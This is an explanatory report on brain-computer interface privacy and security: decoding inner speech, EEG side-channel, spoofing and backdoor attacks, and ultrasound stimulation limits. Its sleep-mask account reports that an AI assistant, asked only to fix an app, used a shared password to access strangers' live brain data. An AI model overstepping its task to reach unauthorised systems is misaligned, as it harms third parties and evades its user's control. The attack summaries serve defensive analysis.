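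In motor cortex, inner speech looks like a weaker copy of attempted speech. Three participants imagined saying sentences they had been shown, and a decoder turned the signals into text live. It got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and between 26% and 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. This was still intended output, because the participants wanted the system to decode the sentences. More worryingly, decoders trained only on attempted speech also decoded inner speech better than chance. A device built for attempted speech could therefore unintentionally respond to inner speech as well.

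Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech that participants had not been told to produce. In one task, a woman memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in the same order. While she waited to move, activity in the speech area carried information about all three arrows. It carried none when she had to remember a single arrow, or when the researchers showed her the path as a drawing. She was probably silently repeating something like "up, right, up". The signal grew stronger when the researchers told her to remember the arrows as words. The effect was weaker in a second participant.

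In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each count, which suggests the system was picking up silent counting. The system's language model could also have caused this pattern, because a normal language model favours familiar sequences and might produce "four" after "three" regardless of brain activity. The researchers replaced it with a model that chose each number independently, and the numbers still rose.

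Finally, the researchers asked participants to think about something open-ended, such as a favourite quote from a film. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. The team declined to publish it because they could not tell whether it reflected what participants were thinking.

These experiments show that a speech implant can reveal some thoughts the user didn't mean to share. Those thoughts were short and highly structured, and the researchers knew roughly what to look for. This falls far short of transcribing someone's private reflections, which may not be possible for some people because they don't think in words often enough. Results also differ greatly between people. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, which used electrodes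 in a different brain region, live decoding of imagined words was 79% accurate in one participant and 23% in the other.

Kunz and colleagues also tested two ways to stop the leaks. The first, for devices that decode attempted speech, is to include examples of inner speech, labelled as silence, in the decoder's training data. In tests on stored recordings, the decoder then ignored inner speech and decoded attempted speech as accurately as before. This works because the brain signals also differ depending on whether the person is trying to speak, a difference the researchers call "motor intent".

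The second is a password for a device that decodes inner speech. The system produces no text until the user imagines saying a particular keyword. In live tests with one participant, it correctly identified whether the keyword was present 98.75% of the time. Missing the keyword would merely annoy the user, but detecting it by mistake would unlock the device when the user wanted privacy.

The password guards well against accidents, like the unintended message to an AI agent in Bashkansky's scenario, but much less well against the company or an intruder. The device has to monitor inner speech constantly to notice the keyword, so brain signals still reach the decoder while it is locked. Anyone who can copy those signals can run a different decoder without a lock. To use such a password, a Merge device would also need recordings good enough to recognise an imagined word, and none of the ultrasound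 experiments attempted this.

### Text decoded without surgery

A headset that decoded text through the skull would put far more people at risk than an implant would. The best non-invasive results so far come from MEG, which detects the brain's magnetic fields with bulky equipment. EEG is portable but less accurate. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025), d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues tested one system from Meta on both, using recordings of 723 people who read or listened to a total of five million words in three languages. MEG was easier to decode than EEG, and reading was easier than listening.

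In November 2026, *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) reported that its system placed the correct word among its ten best guesses 64.12% of the time, averaged so that rare words count as much as common ones. That is almost 17 percentage points better than an earlier system. The result is still far from readable text, because ten candidates for each word do not yet form a sentence.

Systems still decode full sentences poorly. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a system trained on ten hours of MEG from each person that still had a character error rate of 65.8%. This rate is the number of characters a program would have to change, add or delete to correct the transcript, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. Another system matched more words than its predecessors but had a character error rate of 99.8%, so a transcript can be almost entirely wrong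 even when word overlap has improved.

Some earlier progress may also have come from a flaw in the tests. When a decoder processes neighbouring words together, their recordings can overlap, and the decoder can use the timing instead of the brain's response to each word. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) prevents this by building test sentences from words recorded at separate moments. The test uses 92 words and combines up to five recordings of each. Combining recordings makes sense for a patient who can try again, but an eavesdropper would usually have only one recording of a passing thought.

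EEG researchers increasingly try to recover keywords or general meaning instead of every word. *Brain-CLIPLM* extracts a few keywords from the signal, then uses a large language model to write a sentence around them. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* starts from the hypothesis that a broad category of meaning is much easier to identify from EEG than a particular sentence. If that is right, the privacy risk will arrive before the useful product, because an advertiser who knows that a user was thinking about pregnancy or debt does not need the exact sentence.

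All of these non-invasive experiments share a weakness as evidence about private thought. Participants heard or read words the researchers had chosen, so the researchers knew the right answers. Hearing a sentence also produces a strong, well-timed response that an idle thought may lack.

### Moods, traits and illness

The slowness of ultrasound offers little protection against inferring traits such as mood or illness. Unlike words, these last for hours or years, so a device can average many recordings. Griggs and colleagues suggest that ultrasound may be particularly suited to monitoring signs of psychiatric disorders. Norman and colleagues describe decoding mood as a future use and hope the two technologies will mature together. Both groups have patients in mind, and neither decoded a mood. But the same ability in a consumer device would let its maker monitor a customer's mental health.

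Brain recordings can reveal some medical information without the person's cooperation. *Functional Ultrasound Imaging of Auditory Responses in Comatose Patients* (2025) reports responses to sound in three patients in deep comas, after surgeons had removed part of each patient's skull. The patients could not consent, train a decoder or follow an instruction. The recordings showed only that a brain region reacted to sound, which is much simpler than a thought, but a doctor or an insurer might care a great deal about it.

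Even the record of how well a BCI works may reveal information about its user. Card and colleagues found that fatigue affected how accurately their system decoded the man's sentences. A company with months of such data might be able to track a customer's fatigue, and perhaps the progress of a disease, without a new decoder.

The studies behind the Norwegian editorial's warning about sexual orientation and political ideology show only that such inferences have some potential. A program that does better than chance in a laboratory can still be wrong about most of the people it flags elsewhere. Suppose a program detects an illness in 80% of people who have it and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't. If 50 of a company's 1,000 users have the illness, the program will flag 40 of them along with 190 healthy people, so more than four in five of the people it flags will be healthy. A company might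 still sell these unreliable inferences, and the healthy people might never learn why an insurer refused them.

### Recognising a person from a recording

Removing the name from a brain recording does not make it anonymous. In 2015, Emily Finn and colleagues at Yale identified individuals within a group by matching the pattern of activity across brain regions in one fMRI scan with the pattern in another. Identifying someone this way requires a second recording already linked to their name, which a company that sells headsets would have for every registered customer.

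The ultrasound experiments suggest that a Merge-style recording might be just as distinctive. To reuse a decoder, Griggs and colleagues lined up the blood vessels in a new image with those from an earlier session, which took less than a minute. One decoder worked even though it was trained on data from 42 days before. This shows that the anatomy in the image stays stable enough to match over weeks. The experiments did not test re-identification, because the researchers already knew which monkey they were scanning and did not try to distinguish it from others.

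The information that accompanies a recording may identify someone sooner than the recording itself. Kunz and colleagues made their neural data public, which helps other scientists check the work, and they refer to participants only by codes. But their paper, like many medical papers, also gives each participant's age, sex, diagnosis and month of surgery. Very few people have such an implant, so a friend or colleague could probably recognise a participant from these details. Decoded text would cause the same problem for consumers, since people mention their own names, families and jobs.

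### Which limits better AI could remove

Better software can extract more from an existing recording. Yang and Duan improved decoding by changing only the rule that turned features of the brain signals into words. Stored recordings are therefore a lasting risk, and deleting them is the only sure protection.

Decoders will also likely need less personal training data, though they will probably still need some. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that many hours from each person help more than recordings from many people. That conclusion came from only eight participants, and d'Ascoli and colleagues found that decoding kept improving with more data. A popular device would supply many hours of recordings from each of many people. Users would provide them simply by using the device, much as the home system in California recalibrated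 itself in the background, so their cooperation would involve little more than agreeing to use the product.

Better language models can fill gaps in a noisy brain signal, but they cannot restore information that the sensor never captured. When the signal is weak, a stronger model may produce a more convincing sentence without being more accurate, and some of what it appears to read from the brain will be what the company already knew about the person.

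The sensor is the hardest limit to remove. When Norman and colleagues deliberately blurred their ultrasound images, the decoder became steadily less accurate. Software may help a little with speed. Griggs and colleagues describe work that took images much faster and tracked the spread of blood-flow changes to within ten milliseconds, though only in stored recordings. They add that ultrasound may be able to measure neurons more directly as researchers develop acoustic indicators of neural activity. Merge's molecular reporters are meant to provide this more direct measurement. If they work, the company's device will be more useful, but its users will lose much of the protection that a slow, indirect signal now gives them.

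## What security experiments show about hacking a brain interface

A BCI's privacy depends on its security as well as its maker's intentions. Neural hacking means unauthorised access to a BCI, to its data or to its control over stimulation, and researchers have been testing it since at least 2012. Most of them attacked EEG headsets, which are cheap and already on sale. None of the experiments described here used an ultrasound device, so it is unclear whether a product like Merge's would have the same weaknesses.

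### A threat model for a consumer device

In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, based mainly at Yale, sorted attacks on a wireless brain implant by the access they require. An attacker might hold the device, use something connected directly to it such as the patient's phone, work from another machine on the same local network, or connect from anywhere in the world. The team expects average patients to face mostly low-skilled opportunists, and prominent people to face more targeted attacks.

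Schroder and colleagues say little about physical access, because an implant is out of reach inside the body. An early Merge device under the skull would also be out of reach, but the phone connected to it would not be, and a thief could take any headset Merge made later. The researchers did not attack any device, so their analysis shows where to look for weaknesses but not how often an attack would succeed.

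The table below adapts their approach to a consumer product and follows the signal from what the user sees to the company's servers.

| Part of the system | Who might reach it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Images or sounds shown to the user | An app developer | Provoke a revealing brain response |
| Sensor | Someone nearby with radio equipment, or a thief | Feed in false signals, or read stored data |
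| Wireless link | Someone within radio range | Copy recordings or send commands |
| Phone app | The app's developer, or anyone who has taken over the phone | Copy recordings and decoded text, or change settings |
| Decoder | Someone who supplies its training data or can alter its input | Make it produce the wrong output |
| Cloud store | An intruder, an employee or the hosting provider | Copy many users' recordings at once |
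| Software update | Anyone who can pass off a false update as genuine | Take control of the device, perhaps including stimulation |

A dishonest developer may want to build profiles of users, a criminal may want a ransom, and a jealous partner may want to read one person's messages. In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, a review of BCI security, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) expect wearable devices to become the most common targets because more people will own them. They also warn that attackers can combine weaknesses. The best-known experiment on stealing secrets did this by controlling what people saw while reading their brain signals.

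### Extracting secrets with chosen images

Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012), in *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, imagined a dishonest developer who publishes a game in a headset maker's app store. Apps for the leading headsets of the time received the raw EEG signal and controlled what appeared on the screen, so the developer would not need to break into anything.

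The attack uses the P300, a peak in the EEG signal about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something that matters to them. A familiar face among strangers or the person's own name in a list can produce one. An app could flash several possible answers to a private question and look for the one that produces the strongest response.

The researchers tested this on 28 students wearing an Emotiv EPOC, a gaming headset with 14 electrodes. Each student first helped train the decoder by counting how often a particular digit appeared. The student then memorised a made-up four-digit PIN and watched each digit from 0 to 9 flash 16 times over about 90 seconds. Other tests used bank cards, cash machines, months of the year, faces and maps of the area around the campus.

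The decoder's first guess at the first digit of the PIN was right about 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It identified the area where students lived in 30% of cases, although they had helped by counting how often their area appeared. Birth month was by far the easiest to identify, at almost 60%, but the students had just read a question on the screen about when they were born. An early test with bank logos failed because the students recognised all of them, so an attacker needs images that mean something to the victim and little to anyone else.

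Martinovic and colleagues also measured how much the attack reduced uncertainty, or entropy, which they express in bits. A random digit carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. They report reductions of roughly 15% to 40% across the tests for their best decoder. Applied to a single digit, these figures work out as follows:

- A 15% reduction leaves 2.82 bits, the same uncertainty as a choice between about seven equally likely digits (2^2.82 ≈ 7.1).
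- A 40% reduction leaves 1.99 bits, equivalent to about four digits (2^1.99 ≈ 4.0).

The lower figure is a better guide to the PIN test. Only the birth month and location tests leaked much more than 20%. Most of the others leaked 10% to 20%, and a leak of that size would leave the equivalent of six to eight possible digits.

Even this estimate is slightly too high, because the calculation treats the results from 28 people as exact probabilities. In a sample this small, random guessing would appear to reduce the uncertainty by about 7% on average. The 20% first-guess result for the PIN amounts to only five or six of the 28 people, and luck alone would give about three.

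A whole PIN is much harder to steal than a single digit. If an attacker could guess each digit correctly 20% of the time, and the guesses were independent, the chance of getting all four right would be 0.2⁴, or one in 625. That is 16 times better than random guessing, but of little use against a bank card that locks after a few wrong attempts. *Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain*, a later study of the same attack by Lange, Massart and colleagues, confirmed that an attacker can recover part of a PIN and described how hard it is to recover all of it.

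The attack would not transfer directly to ultrasound. The images appeared just over half a second apart, but the blood-flow response takes seconds, so responses to neighbouring images would overlap. An attacker could show the images more slowly, perhaps over hours of play, but the EEG experiment does not show whether blood flow would differ between familiar and unfamiliar images. Faster molecular reporters might prevent the overlap.

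If Merge's device picks up such responses, an AI company connected to it could learn more from them than the imagined game developer could, because it would control much of what the user reads. An ordinary conversation could then reveal which names or topics matter to the user, without anyone breaking into the system.

### False signals at the sensor

An attacker can also interfere with a BCI without reading anything from it. In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) transmitted radio signals that EEG equipment picked up and recorded as brain activity. The attack worked on a research headset, an open-source kit and the Muse, a consumer headband. They made a virtual keyboard type any character they wanted, crashed a drone and made a meditation program report false mental states.

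The attack needed no access to the software or the data. According to Bagley and colleagues, it worked through walls from about three metres away, with the electrode wires acting as unintended antennas. The short range makes a mass attack unlikely, but it would not stop an attacker in the next room. Hei and colleagues at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette have also misled EEG models by injecting signals into the recordings.

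An ultrasound probe has no electrodes on the scalp to act as antennas. High-frequency sound also travels poorly through air, so an attacker across the room would struggle to send false echoes. But the probe still converts echoes into small voltages, which radio interference might corrupt. The nearest comparison is fNIRS, which uses light to track blood flow in the brain. Bagley and colleagues know of no spoofing attack designed for fNIRS, but they attribute this to the novelty of the devices, not to any physical resistance to attack.

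### Misleading the decoder

An attacker who can alter the signal after it leaves the sensor can interfere much more subtly. Zhang, Wu and colleagues attacked two types of EEG speller, a system that lets people type by looking at characters on a screen, in *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020). One type flashes the rows and columns of a grid and checks for a P300 when the chosen character lights up. The other flickers each character at its own frequency and checks the EEG for the chosen character's frequency.

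The researchers calculated small changes to the signal that would make each speller output a character the attacker chose. With the grid speller, this worked more than 90% of the time on average in recordings from two people. With the flickering speller, it worked 70% to 100% of the time for six of eight people and less often for the other two.

The changes carried less than a hundredth of the signal's power and were almost invisible on a plot. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on the grid speller. The attack worked because the researchers had designed the changes around the patterns the decoder uses.

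The researchers applied the changes to stored recordings, not to people using a speller. The attacks also required EEG data from the same person or decoder, and the attack on the grid speller required precise timing. An attacker who could meet these requirements would probably already have extensive access to the system.

A healthy user would notice the wrong letters and stop, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but a paralysed patient with no other way to communicate might be unable to tell anyone. If the output went straight to an AI agent, as in Bashkansky's "auto-send" scenario, the agent could act before even a healthy user saw the mistake.

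An attacker can also mislead a decoder by tampering with its training data. In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020) added a small repeating pulse to some training examples and gave them all the same label. The trained decoder worked normally unless a new signal contained the pulse, in which case it usually gave the label the attacker had chosen.

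In a task based on the P300, adding poisoned examples equal to 1% of the training data made the attack succeed about 80% of the time. In two other tasks, adding 6% made it succeed about 60% of the time. Accuracy on clean signals barely changed, so an ordinary performance test would not reveal the poisoning. But the decoders were poor even without poisoned data, and most got only 54% to 67% of two-way choices right.

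A later study, *Active Poisoning* (2024), examined a more realistic attack, in which the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and an unsuspecting developer downloads it to train a decoder. The hidden response can remain after the developer adapts the decoder to a particular user.

Of the EEG attacks, these on the decoder seem the most likely to carry over to ultrasound, because they depend far more on how a model learns than on the sensor. However, public ultrasound recordings of the human brain are scarce, so Merge would probably train its decoder on its own data. An attacker would then have to tamper with that data from inside the company or feed in false recordings through users' devices.

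A decoder that keeps adapting to its user would give an attacker more opportunities. Brain signals change with tiredness, medication and disease, so a BCI needs regular recalibration. Bagley and colleagues warn that engineers could mistake a slow attack for this normal drift.

### Consumer headsets and medical implants

Researchers have found more ordinary weaknesses in products on sale. The security firm IOActive (2016) compared EEG technology to industrial control systems that lacked encryption and authentication, which checks who is connecting. It also showed that simple, decades-old techniques could crash EEG software remotely.

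*I Can See Your Brain*, by Xiao, Jia and colleagues, examined headsets from NeuroSky, which it describes as the market leader for home use. A person up to 22 metres away could intercept the brain signals with radio equipment costing a few hundred dollars. All 156 apps in NeuroSky's store were vulnerable because the flaw was in a step every app needed. All 31 free apps were also open to at least one "remote" attack, though the attacker first had to get a malicious program onto the victim's computer.

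Xiao and colleagues then trained a model on the kind of simplified data such an attacker would obtain, and it inferred what users were concentrating on with up to 71% accuracy. *Disease Detector* (2025) describes a similar eavesdropping attack, meant to infer brain disease from a cheap headset while people work at a desk, walk or jog.

These radio and software flaws do not depend on how the sensor works, so an ultrasound device could have them too. Whether Merge's device has them will depend on the company's engineering and cannot be predicted from the NeuroSky results, which cover only one manufacturer's design.

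An incident from February 2026 comes closest to the breach that Merge's critics fear. In *My smart sleep mask broadcasts users' brainwaves to an open MQTT broker*, the engineer aimilios described trying to fix the unreliable app for his sleep mask, which records EEG. Every copy of the app contained the same password for the company's message server. When his AI assistant used that password, it received live data from about 25 devices belonging to other people, including brain signals from two sleeping strangers. One seemed to be dreaming and the other in deep sleep.

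The mask can also electrically stimulate the muscles around the eyes. aimilios realised that the shared password would have let him send these pulses to strangers. He does not report doing so, and he told the company about the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer finds his smart sleep mask can read other people's brainwaves* says that about 25 masks were in use, but the count in the original account includes air-quality monitors and room sensors.

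This was unauthorised access to real people's neural data, though it was accidental, and the recordings revealed little about the victims' thoughts because they were asleep. No malicious attack on a BCI user appears to be publicly documented, but that is only weak reassurance because few people own such devices. Users would also have no sign that someone had silently copied a recording, and the two people whose sleep the engineer observed may still not know about it.

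Medical implants have a longer record of known flaws. Elektor's *Scientists hack medical brain-computer interface* (2018) reports that Belgian researchers used inexpensive hardware to take control of an implanted neurostimulator, which sends electrical pulses into the brain. Schroder and colleagues cite a 2011 demonstration of remote attacks on an insulin pump, and Xiao and colleagues mention a 2017 government warning about nearly 465,000 implanted heart devices.

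Basic security mistakes occurred in these cases despite strict medical regulation and the serious consequences of failure. The cases leave open whether newer implants have the same flaws and what a hijacked ultrasound stimulator could do to a brain.

### Stored recordings and software updates

Someone who broke into a company's servers could reach recordings from every customer, rather than the one person affected by an attack on a single headset. The intruder would not need any special knowledge of brains. Bagley and colleagues point out that a breach at a cloud provider could expose data from many companies, even if each had built protections into its own app. A criminal might instead block access to the service and demand money to restore it.

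Encrypted recordings are safer, but an attacker can copy them now and wait for a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Unencrypted recordings could reveal more as decoders improve. Bagley and colleagues cite a study that identified more than fifty types of mental process in brain scans archived for other purposes. Users also cannot change the brain patterns that identify them, as they could a stolen password.

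A false software update could give an attacker the most control, because it could change both what the device records and where it sends the data. Schroder and colleagues list malicious updates among the main risks to an implant. The evidence for this attack is weaker than for attacks on headsets and apps, since none of the experiments above took over a BCI this way. Implants still need updates, because Schroder and colleagues expect them to run for 12 to 15 years, and an implant that cannot be updated would keep every flaw that researchers find in that time.

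### How AI has changed attackers' abilities

Shared passwords are an old mistake, and a specialist could have found the sleep mask's shared password without AI. But aimilios, who had asked only for a better control panel, says Claude Opus 4.6 did nearly all the technical work in one autonomous session of about 30 minutes. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a similar case, in which an owner used an AI coding assistant to connect a game controller to his own vacuum.

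AI systems have also become much better at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, observed rapid advances in the most capable models up to February 2026, and further jumps with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some of its tests use simulated computer networks, where a model must exploit a series of weaknesses that experts have arranged.

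These networks are easier targets than a well-defended company because they have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The tests are more relevant to the servers where a BCI company would store its recordings than to the device. Merge would have to defend such servers against attackers with similar tools.

An AI company can refuse to help with an attack or block a customer, but it has no such control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2025 tests, these models were six to ten months behind the best closed models in cyber skill. AISI later found that the gap had narrowed, but cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps in ability.

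AI's hacking ability is improving so quickly that it is risky to design a device around today's attackers. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models have since beaten that trend. A Merge product is probably years away, and people might then use it for a decade. The same tools can also help defenders. The mask's maker, for example, could have run a similar 30-minute check before selling it.

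### Defences and what they cost

Engineers already know how to prevent most of these attacks or make them harder. The table lists a defence for each weakness, along with the defence's main drawback.

| Weakness | Defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apps can show chosen images and read the raw signal | Give apps only the commands they need | Outside developers can build fewer kinds of product |
| False signals at the sensor | Shield and filter the input, and check it for interference | Bulk, and filters miss interference that resembles a brain signal |
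| Altered input or poisoned training data | Check where data come from, and train the decoder on simulated attacks | Extra work, with no guarantee against a new attack |
| Eavesdropping and false commands | Encrypt the link and make each device prove its identity | Power and heat |
| Shared or stolen passwords | Give each device its own credentials, and separate viewing data from changing settings | More complicated logins and account recovery |
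| Theft from company servers | Decode on the device and delete recordings quickly | A bigger battery, and less data for improving the decoder |
| False updates | Accept only updates with the maker's digital signature | Years of support, and a signing key that the maker must protect |

Encryption is harder on an implant than on a phone because an implant must not heat the tissue around it. Schroder and colleagues reproduce a 2020 comparison in which none of seven earlier BCI designs, including Neuralink's, supported encryption. HALO, the new processor in that comparison, supported it within a safety limit of 15 milliwatts. The power demand is therefore manageable, at least for an implant with 96 recording channels. An ultrasound device that images a large part of the brain would produce far more data to protect.

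Schroder and colleagues would save power by requiring encryption for data that leave the implant but making it optional for stored data that nobody can physically reach. This is reasonable for a device inside the skull, but a headset that a thief could open would need to encrypt both kinds of data. They also want patients to be able to switch off the network connection. This would require almost no extra resources and would block remote attacks while the connection is off.

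Encryption does not protect users from the company if it holds the keys, or from an app that has permission to read the signal. Processing the signal on the device protects against both, provided the raw recording never leaves it. In 2012, Martinovic and colleagues proposed a similar approach, in which apps would receive only selected features of the EEG signal, such as those related to movement. They noted that the device would then have to do more of the processing. They also considered adding noise to the signal, but this would make legitimate apps less accurate.

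This choice will probably be difficult for Merge, because the adaptive software OpenAI described benefits from large models and plenty of stored data, which are easier to provide on a server than on a headset.

Federated learning is a compromise that keeps recordings with the user. Each device trains the model on its own recordings and sends the company only the resulting changes to the model. But a malicious user can send harmful changes, and Bagley and colleagues say existing defences solve only part of this problem. Differential privacy adds a measured amount of randomness so that a model reveals less about any one person, but the model then needs more training data to reach the same accuracy.

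A good defence against one attacker can do little against another. Signed updates would not have protected the owners of the sleep mask, and separate passwords would not stop radio interference. Web browsers and servers use a standard protocol for secure connections, but Bagley and colleagues found no comparable standard for BCI data. Until there is one, buyers will have to rely on each company's security choices, which they have little means of checking.

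## Whether someone could alter a brain from a distance

"Remote access" to a brain could mean sending energy from across a room or a street into the head of someone who wears no device, or using a network to take over a device already on or in the victim's head. The commentary on Merge does not separate these cases, although the physics of sound makes an ultrasound attack on someone without a device nearly impossible.

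### Ultrasound sent through the air

Sound passes easily between materials with similar acoustic impedance, which is a material's density multiplied by the speed of sound in it. Where the impedances differ greatly, most of the sound bounces back. For a wave that meets the boundary head-on, the reflected share of the energy is:

R = ((Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁))²

Z₁ and Z₂ are the two impedances. Air has an impedance of about 0.0004 MRayl (millions of rayls, the unit of impedance) and soft tissue about 1.6 MRayl. The share that enters the body is whatever the boundary does not reflect:

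1 − R = 4Z₁Z₂ / (Z₁ + Z₂)² = (4 × 0.0004 × 1.6) / 1.6004² ≈ 0.001

Only about 0.1% of the energy in airborne sound passes into tissue. The *Review of Audiovestibular Symptoms Following Exposure to Acoustic and Electromagnetic Energy* gives the same figure. *Accessory–vagal crosstalk at the jugular foramen*, a paper on shockwave therapy, reports a similar result for sound travelling from tissue into the gas in the lungs.

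Air also weakens ultrasound before it reaches the skin, and the loss grows with frequency. According to *Air-Coupled Ultrasound Systems for Biomedical Applications*, most airborne medical sensing therefore uses 20 to 80 kHz. Brain stimulation typically uses 200 to 800 kHz, which fades much faster in air.

One of the depression trials described below used ultrasound pulses of 3 watts per square centimetre. By a rough calculation, an attacker's beam would have to reach the skin at about 3,000 watts per square centimetre to produce that intensity just beneath it. In air, that would require pressure swings of about one and a half atmospheres, which an ordinary sound wave cannot have because air pressure cannot fall below zero. Focusing the beam inside the head would lower the requirement, but the skull would absorb and distort part of the sound, and the attacker would have to keep the focus on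 a moving head.

A device that touches the head avoids most of this loss because there is no air gap, and one on the dura would also avoid the skull. The realistic danger is therefore that an intruder could compromise such a device through a shared password, as with the sleep mask, or through a flawed wireless link or software update.

*Mind the gap*, a 2025 article on research with implanted BCIs, warns that hackers could use a two-way implant to alter behaviour as well as steal information. It adds that the ethics boards that approve human trials mostly lack cybersecurity experts and may overlook this risk. Merge plans to start with medical trials, so such a board would probably be among the first outsiders to examine its device.

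### What ultrasound has done to people

How much harm an intruder could do depends on what ultrasound can do to a human brain. The pulses seem to work partly by pushing on the membranes of neurons, which opens some channels and lets charged particles through. *Focused ultrasound neuromodulation for psychiatric disorders* (Prasad, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that one such channel, Piezo1, plays a large part in mice. Short, widely spaced pulses tend to excite neurons, and longer or more frequent ones tend to suppress them, but researchers still cannot say when each effect will occur reliably in people.

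The table shows seven of the studies in that review. A sham treatment is a fake one used for comparison. In an open-label study, everyone knows the treatment is real.

| Condition and target | Design | People | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild to moderate depression; right side of the cortex | Double-blind, with sham | 24 | Slightly less worry; no change in depression | No difference from sham after a month |
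| Major depression; left prefrontal cortex | Double-blind, with sham | 26 | Just over half of treated patients responded | Measured two weeks after treatment |
| Depressive episode; subcallosal cingulate, a deep region involved in mood | Double-blind crossover, with sham | 22 | Less sadness at once and milder depression after a day, among patients who followed the protocol | No difference from sham after seven days |
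| Mood, anxiety and trauma disorders; left amygdala | Sham for the brain-activity test, open-label for treatment | 29 | Lower amygdala activity; milder symptoms | Improved over three weeks of treatment |
| Major depression; front of the brain | Open-label | 20 | Most patients responded | Measured up to a day after the last session |
| Treatment-resistant depression; subcallosal cingulate | Open-label | 5 | Depression scores improved by 61% on average | Mostly faded within four to five weeks |
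| Major depression; subcallosal cingulate | Case report | 1 | Depression score fell from 11 to 0 within a day | 44 days |

The largest improvements come from the studies least able to rule out a placebo effect. The case report, the five-person study and the 20-person study had no sham group. The research team for the 20-person study, *Transcranial focused ultrasound targeting the default mode network* (Schachtner, Dahill-Fuchel and colleagues, 2025), included employees of Openwater, which makes the device. In the 22-person trial, the benefit was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone who had enrolled. The 26-person trial is the best evidence for a substantial effect on mood, but it is small. A systematic review, *High-intensity focused ultrasound (HIFU) and low-intensity focused ultrasound (LIFU) as neurosurgical approaches*, found only five psychiatric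 studies of low-intensity ultrasound, with 138 participants in total.

These trials also differed from an attack because the patients wanted treatment and researchers chose the targets to relieve symptoms. Nobody has tried to make people sadder or more anxious with ultrasound, for ethical reasons. A device that can reach a brain region involved in mood might be able to worsen mood, but success in treating depression does not prove this. Unlike the researchers, an attacker could run as many sessions as they wanted on someone who wears a device every day.

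The hardware for such a wearable is more developed than the treatment. *A Wearable, Steerable, Transcranial Low‐Intensity Focused Ultrasound System* reports no adverse events in a safety test on 20 people, at a dose the device's developers call conservative. The device can move its focus within the brain, so someone who took over its controls might be able to aim it at a different target within its range.

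Simple movements are easier to influence than moods. In Nautilus' *Big Brother of the Brain Is Here*, the Harvard neurologist Alvaro Pascual-Leone says his laboratory can detect which hand a person is preparing to move, then stimulate the brain to make the person move it faster or move the other hand instead. He says people then explain the movement as their own choice. If he is right, a victim might not notice an attack. But he was describing a laboratory demonstration in an interview, and he added that in humans "we can affect only very simple things right now".

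### What the exposure limits protect against

Researchers limit the strength of ultrasound because it can damage tissue in two ways. Large pressure swings can make bubbles form and collapse, a process called cavitation, and absorbed sound produces heat. The usual measure of the cavitation risk is the mechanical index:

MI = peak negative pressure in megapascals / √(frequency in megahertz)

The 22-person depression trial used 1 megapascal at 0.65 megahertz. Without correction for losses in tissue, this gives a mechanical index of 1 / √0.65, or about 1.24. In *ITRUSST Consensus on Biophysical Safety for Transcranial Ultrasound Stimulation* (Aubry, Attali and colleagues, 2025), an international group of experts considers the mechanical risk non-significant up to 1.9, which is also the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limit for diagnostic ultrasound. For heat, one of the levels the group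 accepts is a temperature rise of no more than 2°C.

Aubry and colleagues stress that these levels mark exposures with abundant evidence of no significant harm, rather than strict safety limits. Damage may begin only at much higher levels. In the experiments they cite, cavitation required an index above 3.7. *Transcranial Ultrasound Stimulation as an Emerging Treatment for Substance use Disorder* states that nobody has reported serious adverse effects within the recommended levels, though milder ones include headache, nausea, muscle twitches and anxiety. Prasad and colleagues do list a serious adverse event in the 22-person trial, but that does not establish that the ultrasound caused it.

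An intruder who could raise the power might cause physical injury. Surgeons already use ultrasound to destroy small areas of brain tissue, for example to treat tremor. Aubry and colleagues give 10,000 joules as a typical surgical exposure, about sixty times the 160 joules in one example of stimulation. A Merge device whose electronics could not supply enough power for surgery could not burn tissue in this way, whatever software the intruder installed.

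Keeping the power low would not prevent every kind of harm, because these levels concern only physical damage. A hijacked device could stay within them and still change how someone feels, which was the aim of the depression trials. Aubry and colleagues leave such effects, and the question of consent, to ethics boards.

The recommended levels are also meant for brains that contain no ultrasound contrast agents, because gas bubbles make cavitation easier. Some ultrasound reporters are gas-filled proteins, and if Merge used these, its engineers could not assume that the recommended levels would apply.

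### Cells engineered to respond to ultrasound

Ordinary ultrasound cannot pick out one type of neuron among its neighbours. Sonogenetics, the technique that commentators have linked to Merge, is meant to solve this problem by making only chosen cells sensitive:

1. A carrier, usually a modified virus, takes a gene into the neurons. A control sequence attached to the gene can restrict its activity to certain cell types.
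2. The neurons make a protein channel and place it in their membranes. One common choice, MscL, comes from the bacterium *E. coli*, where it acts as an emergency valve that stops the cell from bursting.
3. Ultrasound stretches the membrane and opens the channel. Charged particles flow through, and the neuron fires.

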